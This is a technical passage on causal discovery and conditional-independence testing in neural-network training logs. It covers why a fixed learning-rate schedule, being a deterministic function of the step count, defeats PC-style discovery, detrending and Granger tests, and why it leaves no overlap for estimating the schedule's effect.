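Let $X$ be the step count, $Y$ the learning rate and $Z$ the loss. Suppose the data come from many runs with the same schedule and different seeds, so that independence at a fixed step has an exact meaning. Suppose also that the tests can detect any form of dependence.

The learning rate is redundant given the step count in every phase. Whether the step count is redundant given the learning rate depends on which rows the analyst includes. It is redundant within warmup alone or within the cosine decay alone, because each learning rate occurs at only one step. Over the whole run, the step count adds information about the loss that the learning rate doesn't provide. For example, the rate is 0.0005 at both step 500 and step 5,500, but the loss at those two steps will usually be very different.

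| Rows in the data | Step count, given learning rate | Learning rate, given step count | PC's links to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmup only | redundant | redundant | none |
| Cosine decay only | redundant | redundant | none |
| Whole run | still predicts the loss | redundant | step count only |

The last row is the more misleading result because the graph looks sensible and agrees with the raw correlations. A reader would naturally conclude that training time matters and the learning rate doesn't. Software that uses partial correlation, a linear test, may behave differently. During warmup, it either fails or correlates the loss with rounding error.

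The lost links can also damage the answer to question B, whether one metric affects another. Suppose the cosine-decay rows also include the gradient norm, and the schedule drives both metrics, with nothing else connecting them. Conditioning on the step count would correctly remove the link between the gradient norm and the loss, but PC draws its controls only from the current neighbours of the pair it is testing. If the columns run in the order step count, learning rate, gradient norm, loss, PC first deletes all four links from the step count and learning rate to the two metrics. When it then tests the gradient norm against the loss, neither has another neighbour to serve as a control, so the false link stays. If the two metrics are listed first, PC tests that pair first and deletes the link. A variant that updates the lists of neighbours only at the end of each round also avoids the error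 in this example.

### Proposed repairs

Researchers have proposed several ways to handle deterministic variables. Most prevent the false deletion, but none determines how much of the change in loss is due to the learning rate.

Ordinary d-separation, with a small d, is a rule for finding the independences a graph implies. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (Yang, Ghassami and colleagues, 2021) explains that under determinism the rule remains sound but is no longer complete, meaning that the independences it finds do hold, but it misses others. In 1990, Geiger and colleagues proposed D-separation, with a capital D, which adds some of the missing independences by treating a variable as known whenever the conditioning variables determine it. Given the step count, the learning rate counts as known, so it is expected to be independent of the loss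 even if the graph has an arrow from the learning rate to the loss.

According to Yang and colleagues, it remained unclear whether D-separation captures every independence in a system with deterministic relations. The learning rate schedule shows how it can miss one. Suppose that the step count also affects the loss by another route, such as the build-up of the optimizer's running averages, and that the analyst has recorded only that the step count determines the learning rate. D-separation then leaves the other route open and implies that the step count still predicts the loss given the learning rate. This is right over the whole run but wrong within the cosine decay, where the learning rate also determines the step count. The arrows in the graph don't show whether a function can be inverted, which depends on its shape and on the rows in the data.

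Even a complete rule would only list the independences that a given graph implies. Within the decay phase, a graph in which the learning rate affects the loss implies the same independences as one in which only the other route does, so no independence test can distinguish them.

Two variables are **information-equivalent** with respect to a third if both are statistically dependent on it and each adds no information about it once the other is known. Lemeire and colleagues (2012) used this idea to adapt the PC algorithm. An algorithm that checks for information equivalence can keep the ambiguous links and mark them as such. According to Yang and colleagues, such adaptations detect determinism by running additional independence tests or by estimating how much uncertainty about one variable remains given the others.

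To keep only one of the two links, the algorithm needs a criterion beyond independence, such as a preference for the simpler relationship. This preference doesn't help during warmup, because the learning rate is a multiple of the step count and any formula in one converts into an equally simple formula in the other. In the decay phase, a loss that is linear in the learning rate would be a cosine in the step count, so the algorithm would keep the link to the learning rate, although the true relationship may not be the simpler one.

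An analyst can also combine the deterministic variables into one. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen, 2020) offers a suitable framework, developed for pooled datasets. It adds context variables, which describe the conditions behind each dataset, and runs a standard discovery algorithm on all the variables together. If the step count and the learning rate become a single context variable, PC can no longer condition on one to remove the other's link to the loss, so the combined variable stays linked to the loss. An analyst can correctly conclude from this link that something fixed by the step count affects the loss, but not that the learning rate does. Dropping one of the two columns, as Scheines and colleagues did with deterministic variables in 1996, has the same effect, except that the remaining column's name may suggest a more specific conclusion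 than the data support.

*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) proposes a method called J-PCMCI+. It tests named drivers, such as the learning rate, before it adds an indicator for each step, so it attributes any variation that both could explain to the learning rate. That order is a convention, much like R's rule of keeping whichever collinear column is listed first.

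**Linear models with deterministic relations.** Yang and colleagues themselves allow some variables to be exact functions of others. In their model, each observed variable is a weighted sum of earlier variables and of independent random inputs, called sources:

$$x_i = \sum_{j<i} a_{ij}\,x_j + \sum_{k} b_{ik}\,s_k .$$

Earlier linear methods mostly required every variable to have a source of its own. Yang and colleagues require only that an effect contain at least one source that its direct cause lacks. A logged total loss that is the exact sum of a prediction loss and a weight penalty can meet this condition, because it contains the sources of both parts. A scheduled learning rate cannot meet it, because it has no random input of its own and so contains no source that the step count lacks. Yang and colleagues call a deterministic relation between two variables a degenerate case, in which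 observations cannot reveal the causal direction under their model. Their method also requires that the sources can be recovered from the data, which is possible, for example, when the sources are not normally distributed.

When two variables are related by a curved function, earlier methods can infer which one is the cause if the shape of the function is unrelated to the distribution of the cause. These methods fail for linear functions, and therefore for linear warmup. Even for a curved schedule, they would only confirm that step count determines the learning rate, when the unknown is the learning rate's effect on the loss.

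### How discovery methods perform under hidden drivers

When an algorithm loses its controls for time, or the analyst never supplied them, the schedule becomes a hidden common driver of the metrics. *TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel and colleagues, 2026) measured how ten methods for time series perform under hidden drivers and other broken assumptions. The study simulated 33 kinds of violation at five levels of severity, usually with 8,000 series per kind. Each series had 250 or 1,000 steps and five or seven variables, and the study made about 30 million attempts to recover a graph.

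The table gives average scores for recovering lagged links. Each score is the number of wrong links divided by the number of true links, using the most favourable threshold for each graph. Zero is perfect, and 1 is no better than a graph with no links. In the first column of scores, the hidden driver is a variable that interacted with the others over several steps before the researchers deleted it from the data. In the second, the hidden drivers take fresh random values at every step. Shared shocks are random inputs common to all variables, and the last column adds measurement noise that is also common to all of them.

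| Method | Lagged hidden driver | Fresh hidden drivers | Shared shocks | Shared shocks and shared measurement noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granger-style regression (GVAR) | 0.456 | 0.053 | 0.407 | 0.985 |
| VarLiNGAM | 0.384 | 0.067 | 0.260 | 0.987 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.376 | 0.029 | 0.391 | 0.962 |
| PCMCI | 0.896 | 0.381 | 0.488 | 0.989 |
| PCMCI+ | 0.824 | 0.346 | 0.633 | 0.973 |
| Simple cross-correlation | 0.815 | 0.390 | 0.668 | 0.958 |

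Scores can be compared only within a column, because Stein and colleagues set the severity of each violation separately. Under a lagged hidden driver, PCMCI and PCMCI+, which build graphs from conditional-independence tests as PC does, did much worse than the regression-based methods and slightly worse than simple cross-correlation. Averaged over all the violations, PCMCI scored 0.601, cross-correlation 0.582 and the Granger-style regression 0.424. When shared shocks and shared measurement noise were combined, every method scored close to 1.

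A learning-rate schedule resembles the lagged driver more than the fresh ones, because it changes slowly and can link metrics many steps apart. But it is smoother than both kinds, and it is fixed, while the simulated drivers are random. The scores therefore show that hidden drivers can make these methods perform much worse, but they don't establish how often the methods would err on a training log.

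The benchmark also breaks faithfulness, in two ways. One shrinks the effects towards zero. The other makes two paths cancel, as in the contraceptive example:

$$X_k = 2v\,X_j + \varepsilon_k, \qquad X_i = (d - v)\,X_j + \tfrac12 X_k + \varepsilon_i .$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives a total effect of $d$, which the researchers lowered from 0.2 to 0 in five stages. At $d = 0$, $X_j$ and $X_i$ are uncorrelated, but a regression that controls for $X_k$ can still find the direct effect of $-v$. No control can do this for the learning rate, because the rate does not vary once the step count is known, and adding more variables cannot change that. Stein and colleagues leave deterministic relationships to a future version of the benchmark.

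## What adding the step count to the regression removes and leaves

A scheduled learning rate cannot pass a Granger test that controls fully for time, but the gradient norm can. Question B is whether the gradient norm affects the loss. For that question, the analyst includes the step count only as a control, to remove the time pattern that the gradient norm and the loss share. Because the step count is a single column that rises by one per row, it can remove only a linear trend.

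### Adding time and subtracting a trend

Economists in the 1920s handled trends in two ways. Some fitted a straight line in time to each series and analysed the deviations. Others kept the original series and added time as a regressor, which many believed gave truer coefficients. Frisch and Waugh (1933) proved in *Partial Time Regressions as Compared with Individual Trends* that both methods give the same coefficients.

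Measure $x$, $y$ and $t$ from their means, and let $m_{xy}$ be the sum of the products $xy$ over all rows, with $m_{xx}$, $m_{xt}$ and so on defined in the same way. Least squares chooses a slope $b$ on $x$ and a slope $c$ on time that satisfy

$$m_{xx}\,b + m_{xt}\,c = m_{xy}, \qquad m_{xt}\,b + m_{tt}\,c = m_{ty} .$$

Eliminating $c$ gives

$$b = \frac{m_{xy} - m_{xt}m_{ty}/m_{tt}}{m_{xx} - m_{xt}^2/m_{tt}} .$$

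The numerator of $b$ is the sum of products of the detrended $x$ and $y$, and the denominator is the sum of squares of the detrended $x$. So $b$ is the slope an analyst would get by detrending both series and then regressing $y$ on $x$. The same elimination works with any number of regressors.

Frisch and Waugh checked the result on seven observations:

| $t$ | $x$ | $y$ | $x$ minus its trend | $y$ minus its trend |
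|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −5 | 6 | −0.61 | −0.43 |
| −2 | −3 | 5 | −0.07 | 0.71 |
| −1 | −2 | 1 | −0.54 | −1.14 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | −0.46 | −0.86 |
| 2 | 4 | −5 | 1.07 | −0.71 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | −1.39 | 0.43 |

The values are $m_{xx} = 68$, $m_{xy} = -84$, $m_{xt} = 41$, $m_{ty} = -60$ and $m_{tt} = 28$. Without time, the slope is $-84/68 = -1.24$. With time, it is $3.857/7.964 = +0.484$. The first slope is negative because $x$ rises by about 1.46 per period while $y$ falls by about 2.14, and including time removes these opposite trends.

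The positive slope may not be right. The middle row contributes 4.00 to the numerator of 3.857, so the other six rows together contribute −0.14. The standard error of the slope is about 0.42, so these data are also compatible with no relationship once the trends are removed.

The two methods give different measures of fit. In the example, $x$ and time together explain 96 per cent of the variance of $y$, while the detrended $x$ explains only 25 per cent of the variance of the detrended $y$. Frisch and Waugh showed that this gap depends only on how strong a trend $y$ has, so the higher figure is not evidence that adding time is the better method, as some economists had thought. In a training log the loss has a strong trend, so a regression that includes the step count will usually fit well even if the gradient norm is irrelevant.

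Every lag in a Granger regression is a regressor, so adding the step count removes a linear trend from each lag of the loss and the gradient norm, as well as from the current loss.

### How detrending can delete a real effect

Once time is in the regression, the slope depends only on how the series deviate from their linear trends. Frisch and Waugh's "variability condition" therefore requires each regressor to have, besides its linear trend, a component that is systematically related to $y$ and is not a linear combination of the other regressors' deviations. If the condition fails, neither method recovers the true coefficient.

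They use sugar to show that removing a trend can also remove the effect being studied. Suppose sugar consumption rises for years because the population grows. An economist who wants to know the effect of price should then remove the trend in consumption. But if consumption rises because the price of sugar falls steadily and people gradually buy more, the trend is part of the effect of price, and removing it discards what the economist wants to measure.

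The statistician Bradford Smith warned in 1925 against removing trends for this reason, and recommended adding time as a regressor instead. But the two methods are identical, so his remedy discards the same information. If all the relationships are linear, the analyst cannot tell from the data how much of a linear trend in consumption is due to the falling price and how much to the passage of time, and so has to keep both parts or remove both.

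Removing the trend doesn't distort the estimated slope if consumption responds to a brief fall in price just as it does to a lasting one, because the short-run deviations then give the correct slope. It can distort the estimate when slow changes have a different effect from fast ones. Suppose a network's weight norm rises steadily from 100 to 200 over 10,000 steps, with independent random variation at each step, and the loss depends on the average weight norm over the previous 1,000 steps, with a coefficient of −0.02. The rise then lowers the loss by about 2.

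A regression of the loss on the previous step's weight norm and the step count uses only the random variation in the weight norm. Changing the weight norm at one step changes its 1,000-step average by a thousandth as much, so the estimated coefficient is about −0.00002. The regression attributes almost all of the fall in the loss to the step count, although the weight norm caused it.

### What a straight line leaves behind

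Detrending can also remove too little. Take two metrics that share a trend but have no effect on each other:

$$X_t = \cos(\pi t/T) + u_t, \qquad Y_t = \cos(\pi t/T) + v_t ,$$

where $u_t$ and $v_t$ are independent noise with variance 0.01. The trend has variance $\tfrac12$. With time rescaled to run from 0 to 1, its covariance with time is $-2/\pi^2$ and the variance of time is $\tfrac1{12}$. A straight line therefore explains

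$$R^2 = \frac{(2/\pi^2)^2}{\tfrac{1}{12}\cdot\tfrac12} = \frac{96}{\pi^4} \approx 98.6\%$$

of the trend. This is the figure given earlier for the learning rate in the cosine phase, because the curve has the same shape.

The remaining 1.4 per cent has a variance of 0.0072, which is nearly as large as the noise. Both metrics contain it, so their residuals have a correlation of

$$\frac{0.0072}{0.0072 + 0.01} \approx 0.42 .$$

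In a log of 10,000 rows, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.01, so this false association would appear overwhelmingly significant.

A high $R^2$ for the trend line therefore does not guarantee that the control has worked, because the leftover trend has to be small compared with the noise. Smoothing the log makes this harder. Averaging each metric over 10 steps cuts the noise variance to about 0.001 and raises the residual correlation to about 0.88. A leftover trend of this kind could also explain why the correlations Li and colleagues measured remained after linear detrending.

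In this artificial case, adding the cosine learning rate as a control would remove the shared trend completely, because the trend has exactly the schedule's shape. In a real log, the trend combines several processes that need not follow the schedule.

### Why past losses do not absorb the rest

A Granger regression also includes past losses, but these are noisy measurements of the leftover trend. Past gradient norms can therefore still act as the second clock described earlier, even with the step count included.

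The size of the false result is easy to calculate. Let $S = 0.0072$ be the variance of the leftover trend and $N = 0.01$ the variance of the noise. The trend hardly changes over a few steps, so with $m$ past readings the best linear forecast of $Y_t$ has an error variance of

$$N + \frac{1}{1/S + m/N} .$$

A regression on five lags of $Y$ has an error variance of 0.01157. Adding five lags of $X$ reduces it by about 6 per cent, to 0.01088. With 10,000 rows, the $F$ statistic is about 127, compared with a threshold of 2.2.

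Using more lags reduces the problem but does not remove it. With 50 lags of each metric, $F$ still averages about 3, compared with a threshold of about 1.35. A longer run makes the problem worse if the trend has the same shape over the whole run, because $F$ then grows roughly in proportion to the number of rows. Adding the square and cube of the step count does remove the problem here. It cuts $S$ to about 0.000008 and brings $F$ back to about 1, the value expected when $X$ is irrelevant.

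### Choosing how flexible the time control should be

A separate dummy for every step is a more flexible control than a straight line or a cubic, but in a single run it leaves nothing to compare. Each dummy fits its one row exactly, so all the residuals are zero. Step dummies become useful only when several runs supply rows for the same step.

With one run, any workable control must assume that nearby steps have something in common. It might be a polynomial, a spline (a chain of polynomial pieces joined smoothly) or a dummy for each block of steps. The analyst also has to choose how flexible to make it, usually expressed as a number of degrees of freedom. For the cosine trend above, the choice has these consequences:

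| Control for time, in addition to the intercept | Extra columns | Trend variance left | Correlation of residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Straight line | 1 | 0.0072 | 0.42 |
| Dummies for blocks of 1,000 steps | 9 | 0.0041 | 0.29 |
| Dummies for blocks of 100 steps | 99 | 0.00004 | 0.004 |
| Cubic polynomial | 3 | 0.000008 | 0.0008 |
| A dummy for every step | 9,999 | 0 | undefined |

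The cubic removes more of the trend than 99 block dummies because half a cosine wave is very close to a cubic. With a different trend, the ranking can reverse. Losses often drop steeply at the start of training, so suppose the shared trend is $e^{-t/200}$, which has almost vanished by step 1,000. Over 10,000 steps, a cubic explains only 46 per cent of this trend's variance, while dummies for blocks of 100 steps explain 98 per cent. The number of columns is therefore not a reliable measure of how much confounding remains.

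A flexible control also removes variation in the candidate cause. Suppose the part of the weight norm that affects the loss rises and falls with a period of 1,000 steps. A cubic in the step count leaves almost all of that variation, but dummies for blocks of 100 steps remove 97 per cent of it. If the noise in the loss stays the same, the standard error of the coefficient on that part of the weight norm becomes about 5.5 times as large. Statisticians use the term concurvity when a smooth function of the controls nearly reproduces the candidate cause. It is the nonlinear counterpart of collinearity.

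Epidemiologists face the same choice when they study how daily air pollution affects daily deaths. Both vary with the seasons, so researchers control for a smooth function of the date. A function that is too stiff leaves part of the winter peak in both series, while one that is too flexible removes most of the variation in pollution and leaves little from which to estimate its effect. But epidemiologists can use records that cover many winters, whereas a training run passes through each stage only once.

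A sensible check is to repeat the analysis with increasingly flexible controls, and it is reassuring if the estimate hardly changes. If the estimate shrinks towards zero, the more flexible controls may have removed either a shared trend that the stiffer ones missed or a real but slow effect, and the log alone isn't enough to determine which.

### Random walks regressed on time

The trends so far have been fixed curves, but a metric can also drift because random shocks accumulate. The simplest case is a random walk, in which each value is the previous value plus a new shock. It has no tendency to rise or fall and does not depend on time, yet it usually appears to have a trend.

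Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, found that regressing a random walk on time gives an $R^2$ of around 0.44, however long the series is. The residuals have only about 14 per cent as much variation as the original series, and detrending creates apparent cycles in them. An $R^2$ of 0.44 would leave 56 per cent of the variance, so the two figures probably use different baselines. $R^2$ measures variation around the sample mean, but the 14 per cent figure is close to what theory gives for variation around the starting value. In theory, a long random walk's mean squared distance from its fitted line is 2/15, or 13 per cent, of its mean squared distance from its starting value.

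Conventional trend tests are strongly biased towards finding a trend in these series, and a standard correction for serial correlation only partly fixes this. A significant coefficient on the step count is therefore weak evidence that a metric depends on how far training has progressed. Nelson and Kang also found spurious correlations between detrended random walks.

This applies to training logs because the weights accumulate every past update, and each update contains noise from its batch. A weight norm may therefore drift partly like a random walk. Subtracting a line, or even a flexible curve, treats this accumulated noise as if it were a function of time.

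Including past losses in a Granger regression helps here, because the previous value of a random walk is the best forecast of the next one. But the usual $F$ thresholds are unreliable when both series are random walks. Another common remedy is to analyse changes from one row to the next. Wieck-Sosa, Haddad and Ramdas (2025) warn in *The Dynamic Generalized Covariance Measure for Conditional Independence Testing* that this can also create spurious correlations, citing earlier work by Malinsky and Spirtes.

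### Why no test works for every possible trend

Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that, for independent observations with a continuous control $Z$, no test of whether $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$ works for every shape of trend. A test has a level of 5 per cent if it rejects at most 5 per cent of the time whenever conditional independence holds. Its power is the probability that it rejects when conditional independence fails.

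Their theorem covers all continuous distributions. At any sample size, a test that keeps its level at 5 per cent for every conditionally independent distribution has a power of at most 5 per cent against every conditionally dependent one. Such a test is no more useful than ignoring the data and rejecting at random one time in 20. Testing ordinary independence, with no control variable, is different because shuffling one of the variables always gives a valid test.

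The proof works by hiding $X$ in the distant digits of $Z$. If one row has $Z = 0.7312$ and $X = 0.58$, $Z$ becomes 0.7312000058. The change is too small to affect a typical test, but anyone who knows the new $Z$ exactly can read $X$ from its last digits. $X$ therefore adds no information about $Y$ beyond what the new $Z$ provides, so $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent given the new $Z$. A test that rejects conditional independence on the original data will almost always reject it on the altered data too, where rejection is a mistake. Shah and Peters use binary digits and add a little noise to keep the distribution continuous.

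The theorem requires a continuous $Z$. If $Z$ takes only a few values, an analyst can test $X$ against $Y$ separately among the rows that share each value. The step count takes whole-number values, but each occurs only once in a single run, so no group would have enough rows to test. Training logs also violate the theorem's assumption of independent observations, though Wieck-Sosa and colleagues credit Bodik and Pasche (2024) with extending the result to time series.

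In a training log, the counterpart of the hidden digits is a function of the step count irregular enough to reproduce every jump in the gradient norm. If the trend shared by the gradient norm and the loss could be that irregular, it could account for any association between them. An analyst can rule this out only by assuming a smoother trend.

### Multiplying the residuals

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Shah and Peters propose a test whose main assumption is fairly easy to judge, the generalised covariance measure (GCM). The analyst predicts $X$ from $Z$ and $Y$ from $Z$ with any suitable regression method, then multiplies the two residuals in each row to get $R_i$. The test statistic is

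$$T_n = \frac{\sqrt n \times \text{mean of the } R_i}{\text{standard deviation of the } R_i} .$$

If $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent and both regressions are accurate enough, $T_n$ is approximately standard normal. Values beyond ±1.96 are then significant at the 5 per cent level.

Errors in the regressions bias the numerator. Let $\delta^X_i$ be the amount by which the first regression misses the true mean of $X$ in row $i$, and $\delta^Y_i$ the same for $Y$. The bias is

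$$\sqrt n \times \text{mean of the } \delta^X_i\,\delta^Y_i .$$

This happens in the cosine example, where the straight-line fit has the same error for both metrics at every step. The average product of the errors is the leftover variance, 0.0072, which raises $T_n$ to about 41 with 10,000 rows. With a cubic fit, the bias in $T_n$ is less than 0.1.

The method is doubly robust because the two errors multiply, so one accurate regression can compensate for a less accurate one. In the cosine example, detrending the gradient norm with a cubic and the loss with a straight line reduces the bias as much as using a cubic for both. Formally, the product of the two mean squared errors must shrink faster than $1/n$, so if they are similar in size, each must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

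Subtracting a correct trend line does not remove changes in the size of the noise over time, so the test statistic's denominator matters too. Suppose two metrics have no remaining trend and fluctuate independently, but the standard deviation of each falls linearly to zero over the run. An ordinary correlation test, which assumes constant noise, then gives a false positive about 14 per cent of the time at a nominal 5 per cent level. The GCM avoids this error because it divides by the standard deviation of the products of the residuals.

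Some other methods test whether the residuals are fully independent. Shah and Peters show that such a test can reject falsely even when both regressions are perfect, because both sets of residuals are large in the same rows and small in the same rows. A gradient norm and a loss that both become less noisy during training would fit this pattern.

### The dynamic generalized covariance measure

The original GCM assumes independent rows. Wieck-Sosa and colleagues developed the dynamic version, dGCM, for a single record of a process whose behaviour changes over time, which is the situation in one training log. To apply it to question B, let $X_{t-1}$ be the previous gradient norm, $Y_t$ the current loss and $Z_{t-1}$ a set of past losses. The test then proceeds as follows:

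1. Predict $X_{t-1}$ and $Y_t$ separately from $Z_{t-1}$, using regressions whose functions can change gradually over the run. This takes the place of adding the step count as a column.
2. Multiply the two residuals at each step to get $\hat R_t$.
3. Add the products from the start of the run up to step $s$, and find the $s$ at which the running total is furthest from zero. With $n$ products, the test statistic is

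$$\max_s \left|\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{t\le s}\hat R_t\right| .$$

4. Estimate how variable the products are around each step. To do this, add up the last $L$ products, square the total and divide by $L$. Using totals instead of single products allows for correlation between neighbouring steps.
5. Simulate thousands of series of independent normal noise with these variances, and compute the same statistic for each. Reject conditional independence at the 5 per cent level if the real statistic exceeds 95 per cent of the simulated ones.

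Taking the maximum of the running totals helps the test detect effects that change sign. If the residuals have a positive covariance in the first half of training and an equally large negative one in the second, the sum over the whole run is close to zero, but the running total peaks halfway through. The test can still miss effects that produce no covariance at any time, such as a loss that rises equally whether the gradient norm is unusually high or low.

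The proof that the test keeps its level requires the product of the two regressions' typical errors to shrink slightly faster than $1/\sqrt n$. Wieck-Sosa and colleagues show that a sieve estimator achieves this for locally stationary processes, which change smoothly enough to look stationary over short windows. Their sieve builds each regression function from a limited number of polynomials and uses more of them as the data grow. They outline an extension to processes with a finite number of sudden breaks, but leave the details for future work. A switch of dataset partway through training would be such a break.

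The proof also requires that the behaviour of the residual products change only a limited amount over the run, and that the effect of past shocks on the residuals fade fast enough. Shocks never fade in a random walk, so the guarantee does not apply if the residual weight norm still drifts like one after the regression.

The main simulation used one covariate and series of 250 to 1,000 steps, with 100 datasets per setting and a nominal level of 5 per cent. Wieck-Sosa and colleagues report that the dGCM kept its level even in fairly small samples, and that its power grew with the sample size and the strength of the dependence. The original GCM and another residual-based test rejected too often. With only 100 datasets, an estimated rejection rate near 5 per cent has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the experiment can't distinguish a well-calibrated test from one that rejects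 slightly too often.

A version without covariates is closer to ordinary detrending. It estimates a smooth curve for the mean of each series and tests the products of the deviations from those curves. It also kept its false positive rate at the nominal level in an experiment where two standard independence tests did not. But one series in that experiment had a cosine trend and the other a sine trend, so there was no particular reason to expect the errors in estimating the two curves to coincide.

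Two metrics in a training log are more likely to share a trend. Wieck-Sosa and colleagues tested a similar case by giving $X$ and $Y$ the same time-varying regression function, so that the estimates tended to err in the same direction at the same time. When the function was too complex to estimate reliably from the available sample, the dGCM rejected too often. This is the same failure as in the cosine example, but with a more flexible control than a straight line.

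The researchers chose the flexibility of the sieve by cross-validation. They fitted each regression to every fourth row and measured its error on the rows midway between. This replaces a subjective choice with a rule, but the rule selects the curves that predict best, which may not remove the shared trend best. If the noise persists for several steps, neighbouring rows share some of it, and cross-validation may select curves that are too flexible. Wieck-Sosa and colleagues therefore recommend a wider gap between the rows when the dependence lasts longer.

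**Granger causality.** Granger's original definition is about forecast errors. Wieck-Sosa and colleagues also discuss *strong* Granger causality, which is about conditional independence. $X$ is strongly non-causal for $Y$ if, at every step, $Y_t$ is independent of the entire past of $X$ given the past of the other series. They propose using the dGCM to detect violations of this condition when relationships are nonlinear and change over time. It would therefore suit the relationship between the gradient norm and the loss, which changes with the learning rate.

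They also note that the predictive definition matches causation only under strict conditions. The weights affect both the gradient norm and the loss, and past losses do not capture the state of the weights, so even a perfectly calibrated test could reject the null hypothesis when the gradient norm has no effect on the loss.

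## No step is observed at two learning rates

A better control for time helps answer question B but not question A, the effect of the schedule itself. To estimate what a different learning rate would have done at step 5,000, an analyst needs records of step 5,000 at more than one rate, but a fixed schedule provides only one.

What is missing is overlap, which epidemiologists usually call positivity. Let $A$ be the cause, $Y$ the outcome and $Z$ the controls. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, define it as the condition that

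$$\Pr(A = a \mid Z = z) \ \ge\ \epsilon\ >\ 0$$

for every value $a$ in the comparison and every $z$ that occurs in the population. The condition matters because of the formula for $E[Y^a]$, the average outcome if every unit had received $a$:

$$E[Y^a] = \sum_z E[Y \mid A=a,\ Z=z]\,\Pr(Z=z).$$

The analyst averages the outcome over the units with $A=a$ at each value $z$ of the controls $Z$, then weights each average by how common that value is. If no unit with $Z=z$ can have $A=a$, there is nothing to average at that value and the formula is undefined.

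Now let $A$ be the learning rate and $Z$ the step count. Under a fixed schedule,

$$\Pr(A = a \mid t) = \begin{cases} 1, & a = \eta_t,\\ 0, & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the running example, the learning rate at step 5,000 is always 0.000587, so every other rate has probability zero. Each of the 10,000 steps likewise has only one possible rate. The rate 0.0005 occurs at both step 500 and step 5,500, but this does not create overlap, which requires more than one possible rate at the same step.

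### Structural and practical violations

A violation is structural if some units could not have received the treatment, and practical if they could have but few or none in the sample did. Zivich and colleagues give an example with 246 people, in which all 15 members of one subgroup took the treatment. Perhaps nobody in that subgroup can go without it. Or perhaps each member has a 1 per cent chance of going without it, in which case all 15 would still be treated in 86 per cent of such samples. The analyst needs outside knowledge to tell which explanation is right.

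More data can resolve a practical violation, because a large enough sample would eventually include untreated members of the subgroup. A structural violation remains even with an infinite sample, as Hoffman, Salazar-Barreto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies*.

The training code shows that a learning-rate schedule allows only one rate at each step. *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025) describes structural positivity violations as values that are impossible "by design or mechanism", and the schedule rules out all other rates by design. Running the same schedule with a thousand new seeds would add a thousand rows for step 5,000, all at a rate of 0.000587.

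Time can remove overlap in medical records too. *Impact of methodological choices in comparative effectiveness studies* compares two drugs for multiple sclerosis, natalizumab and fingolimod. Patients from before fingolimod became available could only have received natalizumab. Including them moved the results further from the main analysis than any other choice the researchers examined.

### How a model returns an estimate anyway

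A nonlinear schedule can remove collinearity, but it doesn't create overlap. If the learning rate rises in a straight line for the first half of a run and falls at the same speed for the second half, it has no correlation with the step count, so its variance inflation factor is exactly 1. Each step still has only one learning rate. Regression software would report NA if the schedule were a single straight line, but here it reports a coefficient and a standard error without warning that the estimate depends on extrapolation.

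Suppose that during the decay phase of the running example the loss follows

$$Y_t = 2.5 + 0.5\cos\theta_t, \qquad \theta_t = \frac{\pi(t-1{,}000)}{9{,}000}.$$

Suppose we want to know what the loss at step 5,000 would have been if the experimenter had doubled every learning rate. For simplicity, assume the loss depends only on the learning rate logged in the same row. A regression on the intercept, the step count and the learning rate fits perfectly and returns model 1 in the table below, with a coefficient of zero on the step count. Model 2 gives the same fitted value as model 1 at every step of the decay phase.

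| Model | Loss at step 5,000, actual rate | Loss at step 5,000, doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1: $\;2 + 1{,}000\,\eta_t$ | 2.59 | 3.17 |
| 2: $\;3 + \cos\theta_t - 1{,}000\,\eta_t$ | 2.59 | 2.00 |

Doubling the rate raises the loss by 0.59 in model 1 and lowers it by 0.59 in model 2. The regression produced model 1 only because the analyst restricted time to a linear effect. Every row of the log is also consistent with model 2, though few people would propose it unprompted.

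A more flexible model exposes the problem but does not solve it. Let the loss be $g(t) + f(\eta_t)$, for any functions $g$ and $f$. Because $\eta_t$ is a function of $t$, we can replace $f(\eta_t)$ by $f(\eta_t) + k(\eta_t)$ and $g(t)$ by $g(t) - k(\eta_t)$, for any function $k$, without changing any fitted value. The log therefore places no restriction on $f$. It does determine how $g$ differs between two steps with the same learning rate, such as 500 and 5,500, but this difference is an effect of time.

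The doubled rate in this example, 0.00117, also exceeds the peak of 0.001, so no step of the run uses it. Even an analyst who is sure that time has no effect must guess what happens above 0.001. A version of model 1 that levels off at the peak rate predicts a loss of 3.0, but a network that becomes unstable at high rates could have a much higher loss.

Machine learning does not avoid this choice. Under the doubled rate, a decision tree that splits the rows by step count would predict a loss of about 2.59, from the rows around step 5,000, while a tree that splits them by learning rate would predict about 3.0, from the rows near the peak. Zivich and colleagues make the same point with a random forest, which averages many trees, in their example of 246 people. With at least 10 people in each final group, the forest estimated treatment probabilities close to those of a simple parametric model.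 With a minimum of five, it could estimate a probability of zero, which made the calculation fail by dividing by zero.

*A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (Dawid and Constantinou, 2014) gives a minimal example. A first measurement $L_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a second is $L_2 = L_1 + A$, where $A = 1$ means treatment. Nobody in the observed data is treated, so a rule that predicts $L_2 = L_1$ for the untreated and $L_2 = 0$ for the treated fits the data perfectly. If everyone is treated, the rule is always wrong, because $L_2$ is then 1 or 2.

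### The gradient norm in a single run

Unlike the learning rate, the gradient norm (the candidate cause in question B) could have been different at step 5,000 if the batch had been different, so overlap can hold in principle. It is violated in practice because a single run records only one gradient norm at that step. The analyst therefore has to rely on comparisons with neighbouring steps by smoothing over the step count. A longer run does not add a second row for step 5,000, although another seed would.

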